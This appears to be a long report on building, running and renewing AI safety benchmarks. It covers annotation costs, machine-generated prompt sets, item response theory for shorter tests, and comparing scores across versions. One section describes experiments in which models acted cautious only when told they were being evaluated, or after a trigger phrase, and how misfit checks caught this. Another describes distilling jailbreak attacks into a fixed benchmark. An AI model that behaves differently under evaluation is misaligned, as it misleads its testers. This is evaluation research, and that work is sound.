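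Keeping prompts secret doesn't fully protect them either. To test a commercial model, the tester usually has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, and the developer could keep them. A contract can forbid training on them, but outsiders would struggle to confirm that the developer had complied. When the developer owns the list, as OpenAI does with its Production Benchmarks, outsiders can't see the prompts, but the company with the most to gain from tuning to them can.

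Other protections leave the items public. A benchmark's makers can add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the file and remove it from their training data. Chen and colleagues note that this works only if developers look for the string and want to remove the file. The method also fails when someone copies a request without the string.

A tester could keep the prompts secret and still allow some outside checking by letting independent reviewers read the whole list under a confidentiality agreement, or by publishing a random sample of items after retiring them. MLCommons divides AILuminate into practice prompts, which developers can use, and hidden prompts for official results. If the two sets are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the practice prompts has probably learned something specific to them. Publishing both scores for every model would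 be an easy way to look for the gap that Young could not isolate.

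## What it costs to build, run and maintain a prompt set

When prompts leak or become too easy, someone has to write new ones, run models on them and judge the replies. These costs fall at different times:

| Cost | When someone pays it | SORRY-Bench's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking items | Once for each version | Nine people, about 49 requests each |
| Running models | For every model tested | 440 to 9,240 prompts per model |
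| Judging replies | Human labels once, then a charge for every model | 50 hours of labelling, then minutes per model |
| Keeping items and categories current | For as long as people use the list | One category dropped by March 2025 |

*SafeAgent* (2025), which describes a way to generate safety tests for AI agents, estimates that a skilled annotator needs about 0.3 hours to write a test case by hand and earns $20 to $25 an hour in the United States. At that rate, 440 requests would take 132 hours and cost about $3,000, and 3,000 requests would take 900 hours and cost about $20,000. A list like SOSBench would probably cost more, because specialists in pharmacology or nuclear physics charge more than general annotators. These figures also leave out the work of drawing up a taxonomy.

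### One full run of SORRY-Bench

SORRY-Bench has 440 plain requests, each reworded 20 ways, which makes 21 passes through the list, or 9,240 prompts per model. Xie and colleagues put the cost of judging one pass with GPT-4o at up to $3, so the full set would cost up to $63 per model, or about $3,500 for all 56 models. The true cost is probably lower, because the $3 figure is given with a time of 20 minutes, which matches the setting in which GPT-4o reasons before each verdict. GPT-4o was faster and more accurate without that reasoning.

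SORRY-Bench's own judge, the fine-tuned Mistral model, takes 11 seconds per pass, or just under four minutes per model and 3.6 hours for all 56 models. If a suitable graphics processor rents for $2 an hour, the whole job costs about $7.

This judge is cheap to run because six people first labelled 7,040 replies. Each spent about two hours on replies to the plain requests and five hours on the same number of replies to reworded ones, which were harder to judge. At an annotator's wage, the 50 hours would cost $1,000 to $1,250. This is over a hundred times the $7, but it is a modest one-time cost. Most of the labels (4,400) were used to test the judges, and a careful tester would need those for GPT-4o too. The other 2,640, about 19 hours of work, were used to train the small judges. Using GPT-4o costs $63 per model, so the training labels would recover their cost after about seven models, leaving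 aside the computing used for training.

Labeling can take far longer in technical subjects. The experts who rated replies for SciHazard needed about an hour and a half for each. At that pace, 7,040 labels would take more than 10,000 hours.

Getting the replies may well cost more than judging them. SORRY-Bench allowed up to 1,024 tokens per reply, so 9,240 replies could run to 9.5 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million, that is up to $95 per model and $5,300 for 56 models. The real bill would be lower because refusals are short, but reasoning models generate many more tokens. Repeating each run several times, as Fraser and colleagues advise, would multiply the cost by the number of runs.

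SORRY-Bench tested its rewordings on only eight models, which cut the number of passes through the prompt set from 1,176 to 216. Its small judge model could have graded all 1,176 in an afternoon, so the limit was probably the computing needed to generate the replies.

### Building a benchmark by machine

Writing the items is the obvious part to automate. *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, August 2025) introduced a system that builds a safety benchmark without human writers.

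A survey of 152 text-only safety benchmarks released after 2020 found that their number had grown very quickly since 2023. In each of the four benchmarks checked for redundancy, about 30% of the prompts were redundant, and for AIR-Bench the figure was 40%.

Zhu and colleagues compared prompts across datasets, so they count a prompt as redundant if it resembles one in another benchmark. AdvBench's two dozen bomb requests are a different problem because they resemble each other. Overlap between datasets adds to the cost of running several benchmarks, but not to the cost of running AIR-Bench alone. The share of redundant prompts also depends on the similarity threshold. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhu and colleagues treat prompts as duplicates above a similarity of 0.75, while Golchin and Wetter used 0.9 with a different similarity model, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

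SafetyFlow starts with two million harmful texts and passes them through seven agents, which are programs in which a language model writes and runs its own code. The agents clean the text, sort it into categories, write extra prompts for categories that have too few, reword and translate the prompts, and remove near-duplicates. They then discard prompts that fail to get a harmful reply from randomly chosen models. The last agent can add jailbreaks during testing.

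Zhu and colleagues produced 23,446 prompts in 94 hours on up to eight graphics processors. They say comparable datasets typically took over a month. They don't report a dollar cost, but their figures imply at most about 720 processor-hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to roughly $1,400, or six cents per prompt, plus any fees for the model that drives the agents.

Papers on other automated systems report similar savings. *SafeAgent* reports about ten cents and one minute per test case, compared with $6 to $7.50 by hand. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026), which covers tests that combine images and text, reports one week and $1.34, compared with months and often hundreds of dollars for manual work. The $1.34 covers only fees for the model behind the system's agents. It excludes the hardware and electricity needed to run the open models that made the test items.

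SafetyFlow's four-day figure also excludes a lot of earlier human work. The taxonomy and 47.6% of the two million texts came from existing benchmarks. People chose the duplicate threshold after finding that the agents' usual setting of 0.9 let too many repeats through. The whole pipeline succeeded in only six of ten trials, so somebody has to notice the failures and restart it.

### Does automation lower the quality?

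Zhu and colleagues' main evidence for the quality of their prompts is that they separate models well. The safest of 20 models gave harmless replies to 95% of the prompts and the least safe to 62%, a gap of 33 points. The gap was still 31 points without the agent that writes new prompts, but fell to 13 without the agent that discards easy ones.

Most of the separation therefore comes from keeping prompts that some models had failed. That step would also keep a harmless prompt if the judge mistook a reasonable answer for a harmful one. A wide gap doesn't show that a request is clear, realistic or in the right category. Zhu and colleagues noticed that some categories overlap. For example, defamation appears under both human rights and malicious use.

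A better test would mix machine-written and human-written requests, hide their origin from expert reviewers, and compare how well each kind distinguishes between models. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) made a similar comparison for Portuguese reading tests. The human-written questions were slightly harder and slightly better at separating strong students from weak ones, but the differences were not statistically significant. This is mildly encouraging for automation, although writing a school reading question doesn't take the technical knowledge needed to write a convincing request about pharmacology.

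Machines are probably good enough at rewording prompts, translating them and adding more to known categories. It is much less clear whether they can write requests about harms that no existing dataset covers, because SafetyFlow's raw material and categories come largely from existing datasets.

### Why some items carry no information

A tester can also save money by using fewer items. The most thorough study of this, published in August 2026, is by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a team of two independent researchers and two from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They used item response theory, the educational testing method introduced in the discussion of SORRY-Bench.

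The method starts from a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 wherever the model gave the safe reply. From the whole table at once, it estimates each model's trait θ and each item's difficulty b and discrimination a. As before, the chance that a model passes an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Take a strict model with θ = 1, a lax one with θ = −1, and three invented items:

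| Item | a | b | Strict model passes | Lax model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 1.5 | −6 | 99.997% | 99.94% |
| Medium, sharp | 1.5 | 0 | 82% | 18% |
| Medium, blunt | 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 38% |

Suppose a tester has one of these two models and thinks it equally likely to be either. If the model passes the sharp item, the chance that it is the strict one rises from 50% to 82%. If it passes the very easy item, the chance rises only to 50.01%. If every model were certain to pass an item, the chance would stay at exactly 50%, and the tester would have paid for a reply that didn't help identify the model.

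The standard measure of this is Fisher information:

I = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information is largest when the model has an even chance of passing, and it grows with the square of the item's discrimination. For a model with θ = 0, the information is 0.56 for the sharp item, 0.06 for the blunt one and 0.0003 for the very easy one. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the estimated trait is roughly 1/√(total information). Ten sharp items therefore give a standard error of about 0.42, the same as 90 blunt items or about 20,000 very easy ones.

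An adaptive test uses this to choose items one at a time. It starts with an estimate that the model is average and sends the item that gives the most information at that level. After each reply, it updates the estimate and picks the next item in the same way, so a model that keeps passing gets harder items. The prompts themselves are still fixed, and nobody rephrases a request after a refusal as an attacker would.

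### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total, so testing up to 192 models took about a million replies. The benchmarks included AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, along with tests of truthfulness and excessive refusal.

They first asked how many separate traits the benchmarks measure. Using the 134 models with complete scores, they looked for a small number of underlying factors that could explain why models did well on some benchmarks and badly on others. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three as follows:

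- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a test of harmful requests in unusual literary styles. OR-Bench-Hard, the test of excessive refusal, measures the same thing in reverse.
- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, another list of harmful requests. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and a set of health questions.

The third name seems doubtful, since AdvBench's blunt one-line requests have hardly any context. AdvBench and the health questions are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that the study scored by matching text strings, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say the names only summarise which benchmarks go together, and their data don't clearly show whether there are two factors or three.

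The factors affect cost because a tester who has already run SORRY-Bench learns little about a model's rank from HarmBench. They also affect averages. When the researchers averaged all eight benchmarks unchanged, the ranking from 25 random items correlated with the full ranking at 0.65. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that they no longer cancelled out the refusal tests, raised this to 0.82, which was a bigger improvement than replacing random items with carefully chosen ones.

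### How much ten items save

About ten adaptively chosen items each from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard were enough to estimate the full score and reproduce the full ranking with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94. Ten items are 1% to 3% of each list, so this method uses 97% to 99% fewer items.

Ten random items would save as much as ten carefully chosen ones, but choosing carefully lowered the error by 18% to 34%. If error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, 15 to 23 random items would give the same accuracy. At $3 for 440 verdicts, judging 13 extra items would add about nine cents. The advantage of careful choice also fades as tests get longer. With 50 items, random choice estimated the score as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. SOSBench's 300-item version, a random tenth of the full list, ranks models almost exactly as the full list does.

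*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found similarly mixed results when it compared adaptive and random item selection on six safety benchmarks. On AIR-Bench, the model ranking from six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from the full list, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On HarmBench, random selection did equally well. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random selection needed far fewer items than the adaptive method to reach a correlation of 0.90.

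Someone also has to run the full list on many models before the method can work. Calibrating SORRY-Bench on 192 models takes about 84,000 replies, and each later test saves 430. If nobody needed the original replies for another purpose, testers would have to run the short test on about 196 more models before it saved any replies overall. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their data, so others can skip this step for a while. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that the method suits benchmarks that people will reuse often and whose items are expensive. If experts need an hour and a half per reply, avoiding 13 extra items would save nearly 20 hours per model.

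The researchers also made three fixed 25-item tests, one for each factor. These are simpler to use because every model gets the same items. The tests' typical errors were between 0.04 and 0.07. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe this in a blog post as about 5% of a standard deviation, but with errors that small, the tests would reproduce the rankings almost perfectly. The correlations were only 0.83 to 0.94, so the errors are more likely four to seven percentage points. Tests with errors of that size can separate a strict model from a lax one, but not two similar models.

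### When the estimates go wrong

School tests have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen questions, but AI benchmarks have few models and many questions, which makes the item estimates fragile. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions and found that the estimates can be unreliable when there are few models or their abilities are unusually distributed. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that Jiang, Kwon and colleagues found 30 test-takers too few to recover the item values well. Spagliardi and colleagues had only 29 models for SafetyBench, which may help explain why random choice performed best there.

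Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed a correction even with many more models. They split the models in half, picked the 25 AdvBench items that seemed to discriminate best between models in one half, and checked them in the other. Those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination, because many had stood out by chance. Adding a statistical penalty for extreme values raised this to 68%.

The formula also assumes that all the items in a list measure one trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tests this for HarmBench with results from 81 models. The researchers hid a fifth of the verdicts and tried to predict them from the rest. Their predictions were much better when they assumed separate traits for direct requests, requests with background text and copyright requests than when they assumed a single trait. A short test that treats HarmBench as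 one scale could therefore get a model's average about right but miss a weakness in one kind of request.

### What a shorter test does not save

An item that every current model passes doesn't help rank those models, but it can still detect a failure in a later one. If all current models refuse a request about nerve agents and the next one answers it, the developer needs to know. A test designed only to rank models efficiently would have dropped that item. A ten-item test would also cover at most ten of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories.

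Nor does the method reduce the work of writing. It can pick the best ten requests from 440, but experts or machines still have to produce the 440. It actually makes renewal more expensive, because nobody knows a new item's difficulty until many models have answered it. Replacing a quarter of SORRY-Bench would take about 33 hours of writing at the earlier rate, then some 21,000 replies to calibrate the new items on 192 models. (The next section describes a benchmark that automates part of this.)

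Scores for the same model can also go out of date. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran TruthfulQA twice, two months apart, on one commercial service under the same model name. The verdict changed on 33.6% of the items, compared with about 2% from ordinary variation.

Item response theory can help catch some models that behave differently during a test. If a model fails easy items and passes hard ones, its answers don't fit any single value of θ. To see whether this check would expose deception, the researchers told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The check caught 90% of cases where a model became cautious only in its weakest category, and 97% where it became cautious only after a trigger phrase. It caught 35% of cases where the model became cautious on every item, because the answers looked like those of an ordinary strict model. Comparing the model's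 θ with an earlier measurement caught most of the rest.

These cases were easy because the models were following a plain instruction and had not been trained to avoid detection. The researchers also set the first check to flag 10% of honest models. If one model in 100 were misleading its testers and the check caught 90% of such models, about eleven in twelve flagged models would be honest.

Contamination would probably be harder to spot, because a model trained on the whole list would do better on nearly every item, as would a model that had become safer. Earlier scores wouldn't help tell the two apart, since developers expect a new model to improve. Short fixed tests make the problem worse because 25 published items are much easier to train on than 5,000. A tester could draw different items each time from a large secret pool, but would have to pay to write and calibrate it.

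## Benchmarks that rewrite their own prompts: AIR-BENCH Live and two alternatives

If a machine can write a new prompt for a few cents, a benchmark's makers could replace the whole list regularly instead of waiting until nearly every model passes. *AIR-BENCH Live* (July 2026) describes a benchmark built for this, with programs that look for new AI regulation, add categories of harm and rewrite the prompts. Two other projects, Jailbreak Distillation and SSP-Bench, also generate their prompts by machine, but they put more work into choosing which ones to keep.

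### Categories from laws and company policies

The original benchmark, *AIR-BENCH 2024*, has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories, or about 18 per category. The categories come from *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which combined eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China with 16 company policies. Its taxonomy has four levels, from four broad categories (system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks) down to the 314 narrow ones.

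As with SOSBench, anyone can look up a category's source, but the source may not be about what a chatbot should refuse. For example, many laws restrict automated decisions about people, but that doesn't mean a model should refuse to help with such a decision. In the 2026 results, nine of the 12 models that providers did not block scored below 0.10 out of 1 on automated decision-making, so they answered nearly every prompt in that category.

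### How an update works

A program searches 16 sources of legislation and AI policy, including the US Congress's website and China's internet regulator. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracts the relevant clauses and translates them into English. A keyword filter removes procedural text, another check removes clauses that don't describe a testable harm, and a person reviews the rest.

A model then splits each clause into separate risks and works down the taxonomy, comparing each risk with summaries of the existing categories. It either matches the risk to a category or proposes a new one. Another step compares the proposed categories with the full list to prevent duplicates, and a person reviews the result.

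The first run added 21 categories, for a total of 335. The new ones include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), autonomous cyberattacks and the use of AI-made media to manipulate elections. They are based on 31 clauses from seven jurisdictions. Of these clauses, 17 are American, and 10 of those come from the Generative AI Profile, which is voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST.

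The pipeline also replaced the prompts in all the old categories. GPT-5.4-mini drafts eight prompts per category, each in the style of a randomly chosen persona to vary the wording. The larger GPT-5.4 flags problems in each draft, such as an unrealistic request or an unclear harmful aim, and the smaller model revises it once or twice. A person can pick the best five; otherwise the program keeps the first five. GPT-5.4-mini then writes versions with a persuasive preamble, and Qwen 3.7-plus, an Alibaba model, translates everything into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

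The update can add only narrow categories under existing headings, and it covers government sources but not company policies. It also misses any risk that no regulator has written about yet. Yu and colleagues similarly criticized the 2024 taxonomy for not specifying what risks might emerge outside official institutions.

### Fourteen models on old and new prompts

For each category, *AIR-BENCH Live* tested 14 models on one plain prompt and one with a preamble, in all four languages, for a total of 2,680 prompts per model. GPT-5.4-mini scored each reply 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance, so a higher average is safer. The comparison with the 2024 prompts used the same judge and only the 670 English prompts from the new set.

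GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets because their providers' moderation stopped every prompt before it reached the model, so the study didn't measure the models themselves. It also showed little about the moderation. A filter that blocks all 2,680 prompts, including requests about academic dishonesty that most models answer, may be very strict, or it may be reacting to the account or the volume of harmful traffic. Sending a few hundred harmless prompts the same way would have helped distinguish these explanations, but *AIR-BENCH Live* did not measure how often the filters block harmless requests. Prompts to GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same two companies, were not blocked in this way.

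These are the English results for the other 12 models:

| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts | Change | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 | 1 → 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 | 2 → 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 | 3 → 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 | 4 → 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | −0.09 | 5 → 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 | 6 → 10 |
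| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.63 | −0.05 | 7 → 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 8 → 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 | 9 → 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.59 | 0.45 | −0.14 | 10 → 11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.56 | −0.02 | 11 → 9 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 12 → 12 |

The average drop is 0.06 across all 14 models and 0.07 across these 12. Kimi K2's score dropped by 0.19, which is far too much to be chance, and it fell from a clear second place to seventh. Its exact new position means little, because the models in fourth to eighth place are within 0.04 of each other and each score has a margin of error of almost 0.04.

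Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and 15 of those pairs changed order, so τ = (51 − 15) / 66, or about 0.55.

The table doesn't really support the claim in *AIR-BENCH Live* that the largest drops are concentrated among the most compliant models, those that answer the most harmful requests. Across the 12 models, the old score and the size of the drop are almost uncorrelated. Kimi K2 was the second-safest on the old prompts, but its score fell twice as much as that of Mistral Large, by far the most compliant.

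Including the other three languages lowered the 12 scores by another 0.03 on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the most, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 overall. English makes up a quarter of the overall score, so the model's average in the other languages must be about 0.49.

### Why the new scores were lower

Contamination could explain part of the drop, since Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 came out after the 2024 prompts were public. But Meta released Llama 3 8B in April 2024, three months before those prompts appeared, and its score still fell by 0.09. The new prompts therefore seem harder for some models for reasons unrelated to contamination. One older model is too small a control group to show whether contamination added to the larger drops.

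The two sets also differ in several ways. Half of the new prompts in the sample have the persuasive preamble. The old set varied its prompts partly through stylised dialects, while the new one relies on personas and emphasises realism more.

The new set also has 21 categories that the old one lacked, which account for 42 of the 670 English prompts. If Kimi K2 had answered all 42 and otherwise done as well as before, its score would have fallen from 0.81 to 0.76. The extra categories can therefore explain at most about a quarter of its drop. Reporting separate scores for plain prompts in the 314 shared categories would have removed both this difference and the preamble without extra work.

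Another concern is that OpenAI's models write the prompts, criticise them and judge the replies. If they share a misunderstanding of some category, later steps probably won't catch it. GPT-4o lost only 0.02, as one might expect if the process favoured OpenAI's models, but Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also lost only 0.02. *AIR-BENCH Live* acknowledges that using a single judge may have biased the results. People could check for this by regrading a few hundred replies, which would take a day or two.

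### Jailbreak Distillation: choosing from a large pool

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, used published jailbreak methods to rewrite 200 HarmBench requests as attacks on four small open models. This produced far more prompts than they needed, and they kept the best 500. Every later model is tested on the same 500 prompts, which would not be the case if each model were attacked separately.

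Zhang and colleagues judge a benchmark by three qualities:

- Effectiveness is the average attack success rate on models that had no part in building the benchmark.
- Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% ranges don't overlap.
- Diversity has two measures: coverage, the share of the original requests that the benchmark includes, and versatility, the share that succeed at least once against a given model, averaged over models.

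They compared several ways of choosing single-message prompts, in percent:

| Prompts | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, unmodified | 18.4 | 75.6 | 18.4 | 100 |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 95 |
| Most successful overall | 81.8 | 71.1 | 66.9 | 77.5 |
| Most successful for each request | 73.3 | 84.4 | 85.4 | 100 |

Of the 45 pairs among the ten test models, HarmBench's plain requests separated 34 and the most successful jailbreak prompts separated 32, even though the jailbreak prompts raised the success rate more than fourfold. When prompts work on almost every model, the scores bunch at the unsafe end, just as they bunch at the safe end on a saturated list. Prompts chosen at random from the pool separated the most pairs, 39. For comparing models, choosing the best prompts for each request looks like a better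 compromise than taking the most successful ones overall.

A renewable benchmark also needs ranking stability, meaning that a new version should rank the same models in much the same order. When Zhang and colleagues built a version with none of the original 500 prompts, τ was 0.822, which means four of the 45 pairs of models changed order. Other changes, such as doubling the number of prompts or leaving out one family of small models, gave τ values from 0.867 to 0.956.

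They also checked whether the benchmark is unfair to relatives of the models used to build it, a possible problem for SOSBench too. Leaving out the Llama or Gemma models changed their relatives' success rates by at most 1.6 points, which is reassuring. But all these versions used the same 200 requests, so the test doesn't show how stable the ranking would be if the subjects changed.

### SSP-Bench: choosing items that models disagree on

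In *SSP-Bench* (September 2026), Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil look for prompts that some models handle safely and others don't. Their benchmark also covers privacy, factual errors and excessive refusal. For the safety part, a model writes harmful requests based on a public database of incidents involving AI. Three small models answer each request, and their results determine whether the next round is harder or easier. A larger panel of models then answers all the requests, and a program picks the final set.

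The program gives most weight to separability, which Deniz and colleagues define for a single item as

p(1 − p)

where p is the share of models that handle the item safely. This is 0 if they all do the same thing and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if they split evenly. The program also favours difficult items, items that differ from one another in meaning (diversity), and items that differ from those in older benchmarks (novelty).

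The models' safety rates ranged from 51.7% to 99.4%, a spread of 47.7 points. On aiXamine, an earlier leaderboard from the same group that uses fixed tests, the spread was 14.1 points. Some of the increase is by design, because the program selects prompts that models disagree on. But randomly chosen prompts from the new pool still put 85% of model pairs more than one point apart, compared with 94% for the selected prompts, so selection wasn't the main reason the models differed. One point is a lenient threshold, since a model near 50% has a margin of error of more than 2 points on the roughly 1,770 prompts. At three points, the selected prompts separated 83% of pairs.

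Deniz and colleagues generated the benchmark three times and report a stability score of 0.966. The score is (1 + τ) / 2, so τ was about 0.93. On the same scale, Zhang and colleagues' τ of 0.822 becomes 0.911, so the two results are closer than they appear from the published numbers.

The old and new safety rankings showed almost no agreement (τ = −0.016), mostly because the old safety score averages two kinds of test. Seven of its nine tests measure refusal, and the other two check whether a model's output contains offensive language. Models that refuse readily did well on the refusal tests and badly on the other two. With the refusal tests alone, τ rose to 0.670, which means that the old and new rankings put about five in six pairs of models in the same order. Averaging had a similar effect when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined refusal tests with a test of excessive refusal.

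The scores for individual models are less trustworthy. One of the paper's tables gives Gemma 3 27B a safety rate of 85.5%, and another gives it 13.5%, apparently with the same judge. GPT-4o has 68.0% in one and 42.0% in the other. Deniz and colleagues report that Gemma 3 models become less safe as they get larger, from 93.8% for the smallest to 85.5% for the largest, but this finding depends on which table is right.

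The choice of judge also matters a lot. Replacing the main judge with Llama Guard 4 raised the average safety rate from 75% to 96%, although the ranking stayed similar (τ = 0.865). A developer who changed both the prompts and the judge could report a large improvement in safety without changing the model.

### Comparing scores from different versions

When the prompts change, a difference between an old score and a new one may come from the prompts rather than the models. Suppose a model scored 0.70 on the 2024 AIR-BENCH prompts and its successor scores 0.68 on the new ones. Adding back the average drop of 0.07 suggests the successor would have scored 0.75 on the old prompts, an improvement. But the change for individual models ranged from a rise of 0.03 to a drop of 0.20, so the successor might have scored anywhere from 0.65 to 0.88 on the old prompts.

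The same thing happens to tests of ability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared models' scores before and after revisions to Artificial Analysis's general index of AI capability. For the same models, the typical new score was between 56% and 88% of the old one, depending on the revision, so a model with a score of 50 could drop to between 28 and 44.

Testers can link two versions of a benchmark with anchors, which are elements that both versions share. In school tests, these are usually questions or test-takers, according to *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025). Sharing test-takers is easy with AI, because a tester can run an old model on the new prompts, as *AIR-BENCH Live* did and as OpenAI does in its system cards. This works only while the old model remains available and unchanged.

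A few shared models may also give a misleading correction. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined two versions of a test that the research organisation METR uses to estimate how long a task AI can complete. Seven models had scores on both. A doubling of the score on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one, so multiplying every old score by the same number would not have converted it correctly. The paper recommends choosing the shared models or items in advance, from several model families and across the whole range of scores.

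Shared items are more useful when the old model is no longer available. If two versions of a benchmark share 300 prompts, and the old model handled 60% of them safely while the new one handles 75%, the 15-point gain doesn't depend on the other prompts. Its margin of error is about 7 points. With 50 shared prompts, the margin would be about 18 points, and the gain could be chance. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* updates older image-and-text benchmarks by replacing only the worst 20% or 50% of the items, so the rest could be used to compare models across versions.

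In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested this idea on refusal. They estimated the difficulty of 293 harmful prompts from the replies of nine open models, with 40 attempts at each prompt. Leaving out any one model hardly changed the difficulty ranking (rank correlation of at least 0.992).

Three of five further models were safer than all nine original models, so the existing prompts were mostly too easy for them. For each of the three, Wang and colleagues generated about 50 prompts that the model handled safely roughly half the time. They ran the original nine models on the new prompts to place those prompts on the original difficulty scale. The safety estimates for two of the three models barely changed. Falcon-H1R's fell from 3.60 to 3.28, which means it would safely handle a prompt of average difficulty for the original nine about 96% of the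 time instead of 97%.

This is good evidence that a tester can add harder prompts without starting a new scale, but it comes from fairly small open models tested over a short period. Wang and colleagues also used the Rasch model, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found too simple for safety benchmarks.

Nobody has shown that anchor prompts keep the same difficulty for years. To limit contamination, testers would also need to keep the anchors secret and replace a few at a time.

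A high rank correlation is easier to achieve, but it can only show that two versions of a benchmark rank models similarly by safety, not whether models are getting safer over time. If every model became twice as likely to help with harmful requests, the ranking would stay the same and τ would be 1.

The evidence that rankings are stable also comes from only a few regenerations of Jailbreak Distillation and three runs of SSP-Bench. *AIR-BENCH Live* reports results for one generated set, so it isn't clear how much of the change in rankings between its old and new prompts would also occur between two new sets.

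### A renewed list after publication

Each version of *AIR-BENCH Live* is static once published. Its prompts and code are public, so developers can train on the current prompts until someone runs the next update. The benchmark also still collects only one reply to each prompt, with no follow-up after a refusal.

A developer could also use the published code to produce thousands of similar prompts and train a model to refuse them. The model might learn only to recognise requests written by GPT-5.4-mini, and the next version of the benchmark wouldn't reveal this if GPT-5.4-mini wrote its prompts too. Testers could check by using a different model to write the prompts, or by including some written by people.
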